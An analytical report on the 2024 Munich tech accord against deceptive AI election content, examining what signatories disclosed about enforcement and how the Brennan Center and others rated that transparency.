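# The Munich AI elections accord's promise of public transparency: what companies disclosed about deceptive election content

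## What did the companies promise to tell the public?

The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections is a voluntary agreement that 20 technology companies announced at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. The companies promised to act against AI-made audio, video and images that deceive voters, and one of their eight commitments was to tell the public how they were doing it. By their count, more than four billion people in over 40 countries would elect leaders that year. *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (Bond, 2024) describes two fakes that had already reached voters: audio that imitated President Biden and discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's January primary, and a recording before Slovakia's September 2023 election in which a leading candidate seemed to claim to be rigging the vote.

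Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said in *Meeting the moment* (2024) that the accord brought together companies whose AI tools can be used to make deepfakes (realistic fakes of a person's face, voice or actions) and companies whose services can be used to spread them. The launch press release, AI Elections Accord's *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), listed as signatories five companies that run social platforms (Meta, TikTok, X, Snap and LinkedIn) and six that make AI models or media tools (OpenAI, Anthropic, Adobe, Stability AI, Inflection AI and ElevenLabs). The others were the large technology companies Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM, the security companies Trend Micro and McAfee, the chip designer Arm, and two smaller firms, Truepic and Nota. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, did not sign.

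Seven more companies joined later: Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr. They brought the total to the 27 listed in the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. Some later accounts, including the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), wrongly say that all 27 signed in Munich. This matters a little for judging the companies' reporting, because those that joined later had less of the year to report anything.

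In the signed text, AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), the companies committed themselves to:

1. developing and implementing technology that reduces the risks of deceptive AI election content;
2. assessing their AI models for those risks;
3. seeking to detect such content on their platforms;
4. seeking to address appropriately what they detect;
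5. sharing good practice, and exploring ways to share tools and technical signals, across the industry;
6. providing transparency to the public about how they address such content;
7. continuing to engage with civil society organisations, academics and other experts;
8. supporting public awareness and resilience.

All eight ran "through 2024". Nobody promised to publish anything about an election in 2025.

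The promise was also narrow in scope. The signatories defined deceptive AI election content as "convincing" AI-made audio, video and images that either deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or give voters false information about when, where and how they can vote. The definition leaves out text, so it does not cover a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong polling date in writing. The companies also excluded models and demonstrations meant for research, and models meant mainly for sale to other businesses. They acknowledged that fakes made without AI ("cheapfakes") can do the same damage, but made no commitment about them. Because Commitment 6 uses the defined term, these exclusions also limit what the companies had to tell the public.

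The signatories did single out research on provenance for public updates. Provenance information shows where a piece of media came from and whether AI made it. The first of the two main ways to attach it is signed metadata. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a camera or an AI tool adds a record of the file's origin and edits, then seals the record with a digital signature that becomes invalid if anyone tampers with it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the open standard for these records, which users see as Content Credentials. According to C2PA (2025), a valid credential establishes only that the record is well formed and intact and that a trusted party signed it, not that the content is true.

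Bad actors can strip out signed metadata, as Smith conceded at the launch. The second method, an invisible watermark, slightly changes the image or sound itself in a way that a decoder can still read after some kinds of alteration. The accord names Google's version, SynthID. OpenAI, which now puts both metadata and a watermark in the images its tools generate, explains that metadata carries more detail while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Young and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can still remove watermarks. Neither method shows how much deceptive content was in circulation or what a company did about it, which limits how informative an update on provenance research can be.

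### How much Commitment 6 requires

In the sixth commitment, one of the more firmly worded, the signatories committed to "Providing transparency to the public regarding how we address Deceptive AI Election Content". On detection and response they committed only to "Seeking to" act. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, pointed to this hedge in Governing's *Big Tech's New Rules of the Road for AI and Elections*: "Seeking is one thing, doing is another." A platform that looked for deepfakes and missed them all could still say that it had sought to detect them, a defence not available to a company that meant to publish something and never did.

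The signatories gave three examples of transparency: publishing their policies on how they will address deceptive election content, providing updates on provenance research, and informing the public about other actions taken in line with the commitments. The examples are introduced by "for instance" and joined by "or", so a company could meet the commitment by doing any one of them, or something else of the same kind.

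A company could therefore comply by posting just one web page, at some point in 2024, with its rules on deceptive AI election content. The page would not need to include any figures. The rules would not have to be new either, and several signatories had relevant rules before they signed. Bond noted at the time that TikTok had already banned AI fakes of public figures in political endorsements, and that OpenAI already barred people from using its tools for political campaigning. A company with such rules on its website could argue that it had kept the promise the day it signed. A research post about watermarking might also be enough, even if it didn't mention elections. The AI Elections Accord press release added that the commitments apply only "where they are relevant" to a company's services, which gives a chip designer such as Arm good grounds for publishing very little.

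The words "how we address" support a more demanding reading, because they refer to what a company does, not just what its policy says it intends to do. The third example also supports this reading, since "other actions taken in line with these commitments" would include risk assessments, detection work and the handling of individual fakes. One of the signatories' stated goals was to "evaluate and learn from the experiences and outcomes" of dealing with such content, and outsiders can hardly follow an evaluation of outcomes without figures.

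A company that took the promise seriously in this stronger sense would publish enforcement figures, which measure the deceptive content or misuse it dealt with, such as items removed or requests refused. Activity figures, such as training sessions held or people reached, measure effort or reach instead. The company would also give enough context to interpret its enforcement figures. If it removed 50 videos, the public would want to know over what period, in which countries, under which rule, and how many people watched them before they were removed.

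Microsoft, one of the largest signatories, evidently also thought the accord called for figures. On the day of the launch, Smith cited the sixth commitment and promised a new annual transparency report from the company that would cover its policies and "data about how we are applying them".

The Brennan Center for Justice, a think tank at New York University's law school, rated the companies' reports in *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The center said it applied less scrutiny where the accord used non-binding wording such as "for instance", but generally counted a commitment as met only if a company completed most of the listed examples. A policy page alone would not meet that standard.

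The wording favours the lenient reading. The signatories listed publishing a policy as a way of providing transparency, so a company that published a policy but not its removal counts did not break Commitment 6. The demanding reading better fits the promise's purpose, because a policy page does not show whether the company ever applied the policy.

### No schedule, no measures, no auditor

The accord sets no reporting dates and no common measures, so even two social networks publishing in good faith could count different things. It doesn't assign an outside body to check what companies publish, and it sets no penalty for publishing nothing. The accord's website carried a *Progress Update* covering February to September 2024, but the accord didn't require any company to contribute to it.

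In a 2024 article for the Brennan Center, Lawrence Norden and David Evan Harris wrote that the accord's "greatest weakness" was that its commitments were vague and voluntary. They pointed out that about half of the signatories had made the same or similar promises to the Biden administration the previous summer, and had since reported too little for outsiders to judge whether they had kept them.

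The companies had a case for keeping the accord's commitments loose. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told the Associated Press in an interview that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that the accord was "not attempting to try to impose a straitjacket on everybody". *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024), which reported his comments, added that the vagueness and lack of binding requirements had probably helped to win over such a diverse set of companies. That seems right, because it is hard to think of one rule on removing content that would suit a social network, a voice-cloning start-up and a maker of antivirus software.

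Some outsiders agreed. *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called the complaints about vagueness and missing enforcement "valid, but also beside the point". Nobody had a complete solution to election deepfakes, and there was no time to impose one before that year's elections.

But this argument is mainly about how companies should handle deceptive content, while Commitment 6 is about what they should disclose. Meta and X could keep different rules on political deepfakes and still each publish, every quarter, how often they had applied them. Bruegel itself said that firms with few staff and little research on deepfakes would struggle to build new technology in time, but should "at minimum" be transparent about their practices. A stronger, practical objection to common measures is that a company can count only the fakes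 it detects, so a low number may mean either little deceptive content or poor detection. That is a better reason to explain the figures than to withhold them.

### What critics wanted instead

Norden and Harris proposed a standard of their own. At a minimum, they wrote for the Brennan Center, each company should publish a monthly report on:

1. new policies on AI and elections, the actions taken under them, and how the company makes sure that they also bind third parties using its products;
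2. its investment in identifying AI-made material and in watermarking, provenance and labelling, including money spent and full-time staff;
3. the results of its risk assessments on deceptive content, with particular attention to unsecured open-source systems;
4. how much AI-made content it removed, how often it blocked users from creating election-related content, and under which policies;
5. any AI systems, software or hardware that it found state actors or digital mercenaries with a record of election interference using;
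6. the number of its content moderators, threat investigators and other safety staff, and how many are fluent in the languages of countries voting that year;
7. the steps it took and the money it spent on public awareness;
8. its work with civil society organisations, academics and other experts.

Most of this follows the accord's own commitments closely, and the two authors argued that such reporting should "in theory" already be happening under Commitment 6. But a company could not satisfy the list with a policy page. Much of the list still measures effort, and only the fourth item squarely requires enforcement figures. None of the eight items covers wrongful removals or provides for an outside check on the numbers. A monthly report was also a lot to ask of the smaller signatories. Norden's more modest question to Governing was whether the companies would report "on at least a quarterly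 basis."

In February 2025, as the accord's term was ending, Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* judged its transparency commitments "weak compared with the Santa Clara Principles", which the article described as an industry standard for social media companies. Human rights groups, advocates and academics wrote the first version of the principles in 2018, and a wider coalition that included the Brennan Center drew up the second in 2020 and 2021. According to the Santa Clara Principles, twelve major companies have endorsed them since 2018, among them Google, GitHub, Facebook (now Meta) and Twitter (now X). Those four later signed the accord, whose Commitment 6 is far less exact than the principles.

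Under the heading "Numbers", the Principles state that companies should publish how many pieces of content they acted against and how many accounts they suspended, broken down by the rule violated and, where possible, by country. Companies should also report how many users appealed, how many appeals succeeded, and how many posts they restored on their own initiative after finding a mistake. For automated tools, they should disclose the main criteria for decisions and the accuracy rates, including differences between languages. They should publish all of this in a regular report, "ideally quarterly", in a format that computers can read. Two further headings, "Notice" and "Appeal", cover what a company owes users whose posts it removes.

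The Principles are no stricter than the accord on enforcement. They carry no penalty, only encourage outside audits, and are not designed as a template for regulation. They also fit some signatories much better than others, because they deal with the moderation of what users post. Meta, TikTok and X could apply them almost as they stand, although a company's totals would show deceptive AI election content separately only if the company treated it as a separate category. A company such as ElevenLabs, which generates voices, exercises much of its control earlier, by refusing to make a fake. The Principles do not cover refused requests, but Norden and Harris's fourth item does.

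Just Security urged AI companies to match the ambition of the Principles, though not necessarily to copy every line. It said they should disclose what their election policies are, how they enforce and test them, and when the policies apply. Some companies had applied election safeguards only for a limited period, which left out critical parts of the election process.

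## What did the companies disclose, and what did they leave out?

Between May 2024 and January 2025, signatories reported on their work in replies to a US senator, in a joint progress update on the accord's website, and in emails to the Brennan Center. The companies wrote only the progress update for the public. The replies and emails are public because the senator and the center posted them online. The largest companies gave many figures on their activities but hardly any on enforcement.

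Activity figures, such as the audience of a voter-education campaign, can double in a month even if no deepfakes circulate. Readers can't tell whether an enforcement figure is large or small unless they can compare it with something, such as the total number of requests or an estimate of the fakes that got through.

### The replies to Senator Warner

On 14 May 2024 Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent 26 signatories a letter with nine questions and gave them ten days to answer. His office published the letter in *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024). Warner asked about content credentials, public education, help for journalists and civil society, contact with candidates and election officials, and detection tools. He also asked how victims of impersonation could report it, and whether social platforms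 would join a common database of content that broke their rules.

The only figure Warner requested was the "engagement rate" of the companies' public education work. He wrote that the accord's impact would "be measured in the efficacy – and durability" of the companies' measures, but he did not ask how many fakes a company had found, removed or refused to make. A company could therefore answer all nine questions in full without giving any enforcement figures.

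MeriTalk (2024) reported that Warner published 19 replies on 7 August. ElevenLabs dated its reply the following day, about eleven weeks after the deadline, and *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024), his office's page, now has 20. The page lists Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota as the companies that did not respond. GitHub and LinkedIn are on neither list, but Microsoft owns both and described LinkedIn's labels in its own reply. According to the Brennan Center's (2025) notes on each signatory's reports, Microsoft's reply also described a GitHub policy change.

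TikTok (2024) answered on the day of the deadline. It said that more than 37 million creators had used its tool for labelling AI-generated content, and that more than 250 organisations could report posts through a special channel. It also said that it removed content that broke its rules and kept searching for new copies of AI content it had already taken down. It did not say how much it had taken down. TikTok could probably have produced at least a rough count, because it must have kept some record of the removed fakes to search for copies, and its users could report a video under a specific heading for deepfakes and manipulated media.

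Meta (2024) began its reply by stating that it had around 40,000 people working on safety and security and had invested more than $20 billion in that area since 2016. Neither number is specific to AI or to elections. Meta said it generally labels AI-generated posts and leaves them up, but removes those that break its other rules, such as its ban on voter interference, whether a person or an AI tool made them. A count of removals could therefore miss much of the AI content that Meta dealt with. The number of posts it had labelled and the number its fact-checking partners had rated "Altered" would be more useful, but Meta gave neither figure.

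X came closest to disclosing an enforcement figure. Fernández (2024), who runs X's government affairs in the US and Canada, described Community Notes. These are short corrections that users write and that X displays once contributors who have often disagreed with each other rate them helpful. Users had written about 3,500 notes on particular images and videos, and matching software had attached these to more than 331,000 posts, where people had seen the notes over 1.1 billion times. But the notes could be on any subject, and they covered photoshopped pictures, old war footage and video-game clips as well as AI fakes. X also stressed that it does not write or rate the notes. Its rules allowed it to delete or label deceptive media and suspend the accounts that posted it, but Fernández did not say how often it had done so.

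For OpenAI, Makanju (2024) wrote mostly about provenance. The company had begun adding C2PA metadata to images from its generator DALL·E 3 and was building a classifier to recognise those images. Makanju said the classifier had shown "high accuracy" in internal tests, but gave no error rate. She also described rules against chatbots that pose as candidates and a way to report violations, but did not say how many reports OpenAI had received or how many chatbots it had removed.

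Microsoft (2024) told Warner that it expected to brief nearly 1,000 people from political parties and campaigns by the US election. It had also opened an online portal where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves on Microsoft's services. Microsoft did not give the number of reports to the portal when describing it, though that would have been a natural enforcement figure.

TikTok, Meta and Microsoft answered the question about public education without giving the engagement rate. On the common database, TikTok said it would welcome "additional initiatives", while Meta and X spoke of continued collaboration. None of the three committed to joining it.

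Some signatories had less to say about elections because their businesses were less connected to deceptive election content. According to the Brennan Center's notes, IBM told Warner about standards for judging whether data is fit for use, and Intuit described how it moderates its email marketing service, Mailchimp. Arm pointed to its role in founding C2PA. A lack of detail matters more in answers from social networks and companies whose tools generate images and voices.

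### The progress update

The progress update has entries from 14 of the 27 signatories. The 13 that did not contribute include Amazon, IBM, Stability AI, Snap and X. The absence of Snap and X is a large gap because fakes can spread on both companies' services.

AI Elections Accord published the entries as the companies' account of progress on all eight commitments, but they have no common format. Google grouped its work under the commitment numbers, for example, while Adobe wrote a general account of its provenance projects. Several companies included activity figures:

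- Microsoft had held more than 150 training sessions for political groups in 23 countries, with over 4,700 participants.
- Microsoft's public awareness campaigns outside the United States had reached more than 350 million people and drawn almost three million engagements. Its newly launched US campaign had reached over six million people, with over 30,000 engagements.
- Truepic, which makes software for authenticating photos and videos, had helped the online political encyclopedia Ballotpedia verify the identities of more than 8,000 US candidates.
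- Adobe had helped to expand the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes Content Credentials, to more than 3,300 members.

Microsoft at least disclosed enough to calculate the engagement rate Warner had wanted. The rate was less than 1 percent outside the United States and about half a percent inside it. These figures measure engagement with an advertising campaign and do not show whether anyone became better at recognising fakes.

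Other companies said they had enforced their rules but not how often. GitHub, where programmers share code, changed its policies in April 2024 to bar tools designed to make disinformation or non-consensual intimate images. It then "actioned" repositories (the folders that hold projects) that broke the new rule. It did not say how many, what it did to them, or whether any of the tools were related to elections. Even a total would have combined disinformation tools with those for intimate images. ElevenLabs said, without giving a number, that user reports had led to permanent bans. OpenAI said it had disrupted "several" covert influence operations, which are campaigns that hide who is behind them.

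In its entry, Meta said it required advertisers to disclose AI-made images, video or audio in political ads in certain cases. It rejected ads that it found had broken this rule, and kept ads with a disclosure in a public library for seven years. Outsiders could look up individual ads there, but Meta did not say how many it had labelled or rejected.

TikTok directed readers to a new US Election Integrity Hub on its website, where it was reporting on its US election work, including its removal of AI-generated content that broke its rules. The progress update itself includes none of the removal figures. Using a separate page is a reasonable way to publish data that changes, but Meta's and LinkedIn's entries had nothing to compare with TikTok's data.

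Some of the remaining text has little to do with deceptive election content. LG AI Research, the South Korean company's research arm, wrote about ChatEXAONE, an enterprise assistant that answers in text and is meant to make LG Group's own employees more productive. The accord covers neither enterprise products nor text. LG argued that because ChatEXAONE cites its sources, it supports trust and accountability more widely. The company also mentioned an AI ethics course with UNESCO that was due to launch by 2026, long after the elections in question. Nota wrote three sentences and used the first to say that "dozens" of broadcasters, newspapers and magazines had signed up for its AI system.

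The update stops in September 2024, so it could not cover the last weeks before the US vote on 5 November. Microsoft's American campaign had just begun, and several companies described the election as upcoming.

### The emails to the Brennan Center

In December 2024 the Brennan Center asked companies for a written statement on the "specific actions" they had taken, preferably commitment by commitment. Like Warner, it did not ask for enforcement figures. Twelve companies replied, 11 of which had signed the accord. The center had asked the other, the data company Palantir, only about a separate set of promises to the White House.

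Several companies had signed both the accord and the White House commitments, and their replies dealt mostly with the latter. Schrantz (2025), answering for Amazon, described safety testing, data encryption, and watermarks in the company's new image and video generators, but did not mention elections. Inflection did not mention them either. It organised its whole answer around the White House commitments and said it had no formal watermarking system yet. Inflection had not replied to Warner or contributed to the progress update, so this email was its only report on any of the three occasions. Google sent pages of detail about its White House commitments, including some on testing for election misuse, but for the accord it only referred the center to the progress update.

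Arm sent one paragraph, and ElevenLabs sent a short note linking to an October update on its election work. LG reported that over 42,000 people a year took its free AI courses and that it had developed a method for detecting AI-generated images with "state-of-the-art" results, but it gave no accuracy rate.

Stability AI, which makes image generators, was more specific about how its safeguards worked. It screened the text of requests for signs of election deception, blocked uploads of pictures of key politicians, and made images of public figures less realistic by stylising them. Its moderators could remove users who asked for election misinformation. The company claimed to be "successfully mitigating" severe harms, including election disinformation, but did not say how many requests it had blocked or how many users it had removed. Before sending this statement, its representative asked the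 center for a call to provide "off record context", which would not have informed the public.

Microsoft's email repeated its earlier themes, but the company's training figures are hard to reconcile. In its reply to Warner, it had forecast nearly 1,000 participants. It counted over 4,700 by September, then gave the total as "over three thousand" in January 2025. Perhaps the September figure included other kinds of session, but Microsoft did not explain the difference. Its US awareness campaign had produced more than 30 million impressions (ad appearances) and more than 20,000 visits to official election websites, or about one visit for every 1,500 impressions. Microsoft did not say in either the progress update or this email how many deepfakes candidates had reported through its portal.

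In its letter to the center, TikTok discussed the videos it had removed in the third quarter of 2024 for breaking its rules on integrity and authenticity. It said it had found over 97 percent of them itself before anyone reported them, and presented this as evidence that its investment in AI detection and labelling had "paid off". But the percentage doesn't measure how much of the rule-breaking content TikTok caught, because it covers only the videos that were removed. If TikTok had removed 100 videos and missed 10,000, the rate could still be 97 percent. The company did not say how many videos it had removed, and the category covers more than AI-generated content. TikTok again directed the reader to its hub for its removals of AI content.

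Six signatories reported on all three occasions: ElevenLabs, Google, LG, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. NetApp, a data storage company, was the only recipient of Warner's letter that appeared in none of the three sets of reports.

### What companies published on their own websites

OpenAI estimated that in the month before Election Day, ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests, or roughly 8,000 a day, to generate images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden or Tim Walz. OpenAI published this figure, its clearest on enforcement, in an update on its website on 8 November 2024, three days after the US election, and repeated it in an email to the Brennan Center.

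OpenAI specified the period, product and people that the figure covers, which is more than most signatories offered. The figure shows that the safeguard was in use and often refused requests. OpenAI did not disclose the total number of image requests, estimate how many requests for pictures of these politicians had succeeded, or say how many users were involved. One person can easily repeat a request several times. A refusal also doesn't mean that the user intended to deceive voters. ChatGPT turned down requests for images of real people in general, so the count would include requests for birthday cards and political jokes.

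In the same update, OpenAI said that about one million ChatGPT responses had directed people to CanIVote.org, an official source of US voting information, in the month before the election. It said that around two million responses on Election Day and the day after had encouraged people to check news organisations for results.

OpenAI had also published reports on misuse of its tools during the year, including some in May, August and October on covert influence operations. Such threat reports describe who ran particular networks, what they made and how far it spread. They would not normally include a lone prankster with a cloned voice. OpenAI concluded that it had seen no evidence of operations aimed at the US election going viral or building lasting audiences with the help of its models. Few of the signatories' disclosures addressed outcomes in this way, but the conclusion covers only the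 operations that OpenAI noticed.

Meta relied on threat reports too. It told Warner that its report for the first quarter of 2024 covered several networks that had used other companies' generative AI, and that Meta had worked with one AI company to disrupt them. The progress update also cited Meta's "detailed analysis" of how hostile actors used AI. The public can learn more about how deception works from such reports than from a total alone, but they do not replace a count of the deceptive posts that Meta labelled or removed, many of which may have come from ordinary users.

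In June 2024, Anthropic published an account of how it tests its models for election risks, along with a set of quantitative evaluations. It had run such tests before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union. According to the Brennan Center's notes on Anthropic's reply to Warner, the tests covered, among other things, even-handedness between parties, refusals, and resistance to producing disinformation. The results measure how a model responds to test questions rather than what its users tried to do, so they are neither activity nor enforcement figures. However, outside researchers can reuse a published test, which they cannot do with a figure like Microsoft's 350 million. Because Anthropic's models write text, much of this work went beyond what the accord required.

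The table covers the progress update, the emails, OpenAI's November figures, and the replies to Warner from Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X.

| Company | Activity figures | Enforcement figures | Published policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | None | Bars election interference, campaigning and lobbying |
| ElevenLabs | None | None; mentions permanent bans | Bars impersonating candidates and suppressing votes |
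| GitHub | None | None; mentions action on repositories | Bars tools designed for disinformation |
| Google | None on elections | None | Requires disclosure of realistic AI content in election ads and on YouTube |
| Meta | 40,000 safety and security staff; $20 billion since 2016 | None; refers to threat reports | Requires AI disclosure in some political ads; labels AI content |
| Microsoft | 4,700 people trained by September; 350 million reached outside the US | None | Blog posts on the accord and its election commitments |
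| OpenAI | 1 million responses pointing to voting information | Over 250,000 image requests refused in a month; no total given | Bars campaigning, impersonating officials and misrepresenting voting |
| TikTok | 37 million users of its AI label; 60 million Election Center views | 97% of certain removals made before a report; no number of videos; refers to its hub for AI removals | Bars AI content that falsely shows public figures making endorsements |
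| X | 500,000 contributors to Community Notes | None for X's own actions; 3,500 user notes on 331,000 posts, not only AI | Bars deceptive synthetic media likely to cause harm |

Voters and researchers could learn from these disclosures what most of the companies prohibited, which of them attached or read Content Credentials, and often where to report a fake. They could not learn how many deceptive election fakes Meta or X had found, how long the fakes had stayed up, or how many people had seen them. They also could not compare companies, because OpenAI counted refused requests, TikTok gave a share of its removals, and X counted notes written by its users. None of these three figures isolates deceptive AI election content, which was the subject of the accord.

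## How did outside assessors judge the disclosures?

Outside assessors generally gave the companies credit for having policies, but found little evidence of how the companies enforced them. The most detailed assessment, which the Brennan Center published in February 2025, judged that six of the 27 signatories had met Commitment 6. The center did not verify the companies' claims and applied its criteria unevenly.

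### The verdicts of 2024

Critics were asking for evidence within three months of the launch. CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* reported in May 2024 that Warner, shortly before he wrote to the signatories, had said it was time for them to "show us the beef". Dhanaraj Thakur, a research director at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, asked of such accords, "what exactly are they doing and to what extent is it effective?" Readers cannot tell from a policy page how effective a company's measures are.

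David Vorhaus, Google's director for global election integrity, told CyberScoop that the company did not necessarily have everything right and welcomed "external scrutiny". Dave Leichtman of Microsoft told the publication he was confident that the signatories would keep their commitments. He hoped that after the election the Brennan Center and other critics would agree they had done a good job.

Outsiders had limited means of checking the disclosures themselves. OpenAI's usage policy at the time barred researchers from getting around its safeguards unless the company supported the work. More than 350 people from the technology industry, universities and the media had signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent researchers who test their models. Without such protection, assessors depended heavily on what the companies chose to report.

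When Sen. Mark Warner's office released the companies' replies in August, he thanked the companies for their "thoughtful engagement" and said that many had clear policies against misuse and tested their models before release. But he found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in the enforcement of those policies. He was also disappointed that few companies gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report it, and deeply concerned that the industry had no robust, standardised way to share information about harmful AI content.

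Warner's complaint that the replies lacked specifics is fair, but this was partly because he had not asked for enforcement figures in his letter. A vague reply could mean that a company had done little or merely disclosed little. He later took a milder view of the accord as a whole. In letters to technology companies before the 2026 midterm elections, Warner (2026) called voluntary efforts such as the accord "imperfect" but counted them among "some of the only meaningful interventions" available.

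CyberScoop returned to the subject in August 2024 with comments from two policy researchers. Matthew Mittelsteadt had looked for "any number" that showed the impact of the companies' work and found none. The numbers the companies had released by then nearly all measured activity. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology criticised the companies' reliance on provenance, a criticism that also applies to much of their reporting.

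Companies left out basic facts about how enforcement worked. Just Security's *Tracking Tech Company Commitments to Combat the Misuse of AI in Elections* compared the accord with companies' separately announced policies and found both "often vague". Companies promised "swift" or "proportionate" responses without defining either term. They also did not specify whether software or human reviewers would apply their rules on AI content, which they could have explained briefly without compiling any figures.

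Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, gave a more favourable account. He did not discuss the accord but praised Anthropic and OpenAI for reporting how people had used and misused their models during the elections. Anthropic used Clio, an internal tool that groups conversations by topic, to study how people used its Claude models around the US election. It reported that fewer than 1 percent of Claude.ai conversations concerned elections, and that a "small proportion" of people seeking election information had tried to break the company's rules.

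The first of those figures gives election use as a share of total use, which few of the signatories' figures did. But Anthropic gave no number for the "small proportion" that concerned misuse. Frazier noted that Anthropic's report was only a four-minute read and wanted "more robust postelection reports", which he thought lawmakers could easily require. His conclusion that bad actors had little or no success in using AI to shape the US elections also relied on the companies' own reports.

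### How the Brennan Center rated the companies

The Brennan Center was not a neutral newcomer. It had already published Norden and Harris's call for monthly reports, and it favoured binding regulation. It did, however, publish its ratings, its reasons and the emails it had received, so readers can check its work. The Brennan Center proceeded in four steps:

1. It collected what each signatory had submitted on three occasions: in reply to Warner, in the progress update, and in reply to the center's own emails.
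2. It sorted the claims in each submission under the accord's eight commitments, following links that the companies had supplied.
3. For each commitment, on each occasion, it rated the company as having met the commitment, partly met it, or not met it. It used "not applicable" where a company said that a commitment did not apply to it, or could not reasonably have fulfilled it with the products it sold.
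4. It kept the company's best rating for each commitment as the composite score.

The center assumed good faith and accepted the companies' claims as true. A rating of "met" therefore means that a company described enough relevant action, not that anyone confirmed it. A rating of "not met" can mean either that a company made no progress or that it did not report any. According to the center, 65.5 percent of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had submitted nothing that time. The rest went to companies whose reports left out the commitment.

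The Brennan Center found that 85 percent of companies had given Warner some information. That matches 22 of the 26 companies he wrote to, if LinkedIn and GitHub count as having replied through their owner, Microsoft. Companies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the eight commitments across all three occasions, and 75 percent in the replies to Warner.

The center also said that fewer than half of the companies had contributed to the progress update or answered its emails. This is correct for the emails, which 11 of the 27 signatories answered. But the center's evaluation file shows progress-update entries from 14 companies, or 52 percent. Counting LinkedIn and GitHub as part of Microsoft would bring that to 12 of 25, which is under half, but the center rated them as separate signatories.

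The center's main criticism, which does not depend on that figure, was that many reports lacked the detail or evidence an outsider would need to verify them. It cited X, which told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not say how they detected it. The center blamed both the companies and the accord, which lacked common measures and outside audits.

### The ratings for public transparency

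The following tally counts the composite ratings for Commitment 6 in the Brennan Center's evaluation file. The number after each company shows on how many of three occasions it reported in its own name.

| Composite rating | Total | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 6 | Google (3), OpenAI (3), TikTok (3), Anthropic (2), Meta (2), Snap (1) |
| Partly met | 8 | ElevenLabs (3), LG (3), Microsoft (3), Adobe (2), Stability AI (2), IBM (1), Inflection (1), X (1) |
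| Not met or not reported | 9 | Amazon (2), Truepic (2), GitHub (1), Intuit (1), LinkedIn (1), Nota (1), TrueMedia (1), NetApp (0), Zefr (0) |
| Not applicable | 4 | Arm (2), McAfee (2), Gen (1), Trend Micro (1) |

By this count, about a quarter of the 23 companies the center assessed on the commitment met it. Google and OpenAI also met the other seven commitments. The center rated Microsoft slightly less favorably than Leichtman had hoped, finding that it met six commitments, partly met the one on public transparency, and did not meet the one on assessing its AI models for risks.

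#### Removal figures

The center's criteria for Commitment 6 include reporting removals of deceptive AI election content. The AI Elections Accord's *The Commitments* doesn't list removals among its three examples of transparency. Removal figures could count under the third example, "other actions", but the companies didn't specifically promise to publish them.

The center did not apply the stricter standard to every company. It marked Microsoft down because its reply to Warner mentioned no removal reports or other published reports on deceptive AI election content. It marked ElevenLabs down for not addressing removals or public updates on provenance research. Yet Google received the top rating even though the center listed no removals for it, only election-related policies, published findings on state-backed attackers, and updates on its SynthID watermark.

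Google's rating makes sense under the accord's wording, because the company had covered all three examples. ElevenLabs had a policy but no research updates, so "partly met" is also defensible. Microsoft's rating is harder to justify. The center credited it with a policy that expressly bans deceptive AI election content and noted its Threat Analysis Center, which resembles some of what earned Google its rating. The center did not cite a lack of provenance research among its reasons for marking Microsoft down.

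OpenAI's ratings varied similarly. The center rated OpenAI's reply to Warner "partly met" because it gave no details of removals. The center then rated OpenAI's entry in the progress update "met" for publishing reports on covert influence operations, although that entry had no removal figures either. OpenAI later emailed the center its figure for refused image requests, but the center did not cite it in explaining its rating on Commitment 6. The center cited OpenAI's system cards (documents that describe a model's abilities and risks) and threat reports.

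If the center had required enforcement figures, TikTok and OpenAI would have had the strongest case for a "met" rating. Among the six top-rated companies, the center listed published removals of AI content under this commitment only for TikTok.

#### Policies and other evidence

The center also treated published policies inconsistently. It listed ElevenLabs' usage policy as evidence both that the company addressed deceptive content and that it was transparent about doing so. Amazon told Warner about policies against misinformation and deceptive uses of AI across several of its services. The center accepted these as evidence that Amazon addressed deceptive content, but recorded that the company had not addressed transparency. If publishing a policy is one way to keep Commitment 6, as the accord's wording suggests, Amazon deserved at least a "partly met".

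Some of the companies that did receive "partly met" had offered weaker evidence. LG said it had used South Korean government forums to share information on detecting AI content, but the center noted that LG did not say whether the information was public. The center based IBM's rating on open-source toolkits, with no report on election content. Inflection received partial credit for items in its email about the White House commitments: a public set of safety tests, user guidelines, and reports that it planned to publish.

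The center rated Anthropic "met", citing only the election tests the company had released in June 2024, which did not measure actual misuse.

The center also seems to have used "not applicable" inconsistently. It excused McAfee from Commitment 6 but rated TrueMedia "not met", though both worked on tools for detecting deepfakes. Neither ran a social network or a public image generator, and either could have told the public what its detection work had found. TrueMedia had also closed by the center's deadline for replies. Zefr had fewer opportunities to respond than most companies because Warner's office never contacted it.

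Because of these inconsistencies, the difference between a "met" and a "partly met" may depend as much on how the center sorted the evidence as on how much the companies disclosed. The ratings are more reliable at the extremes. Google and TikTok clearly told the public more about their election work than NetApp did.

### Did the companies answer when asked?

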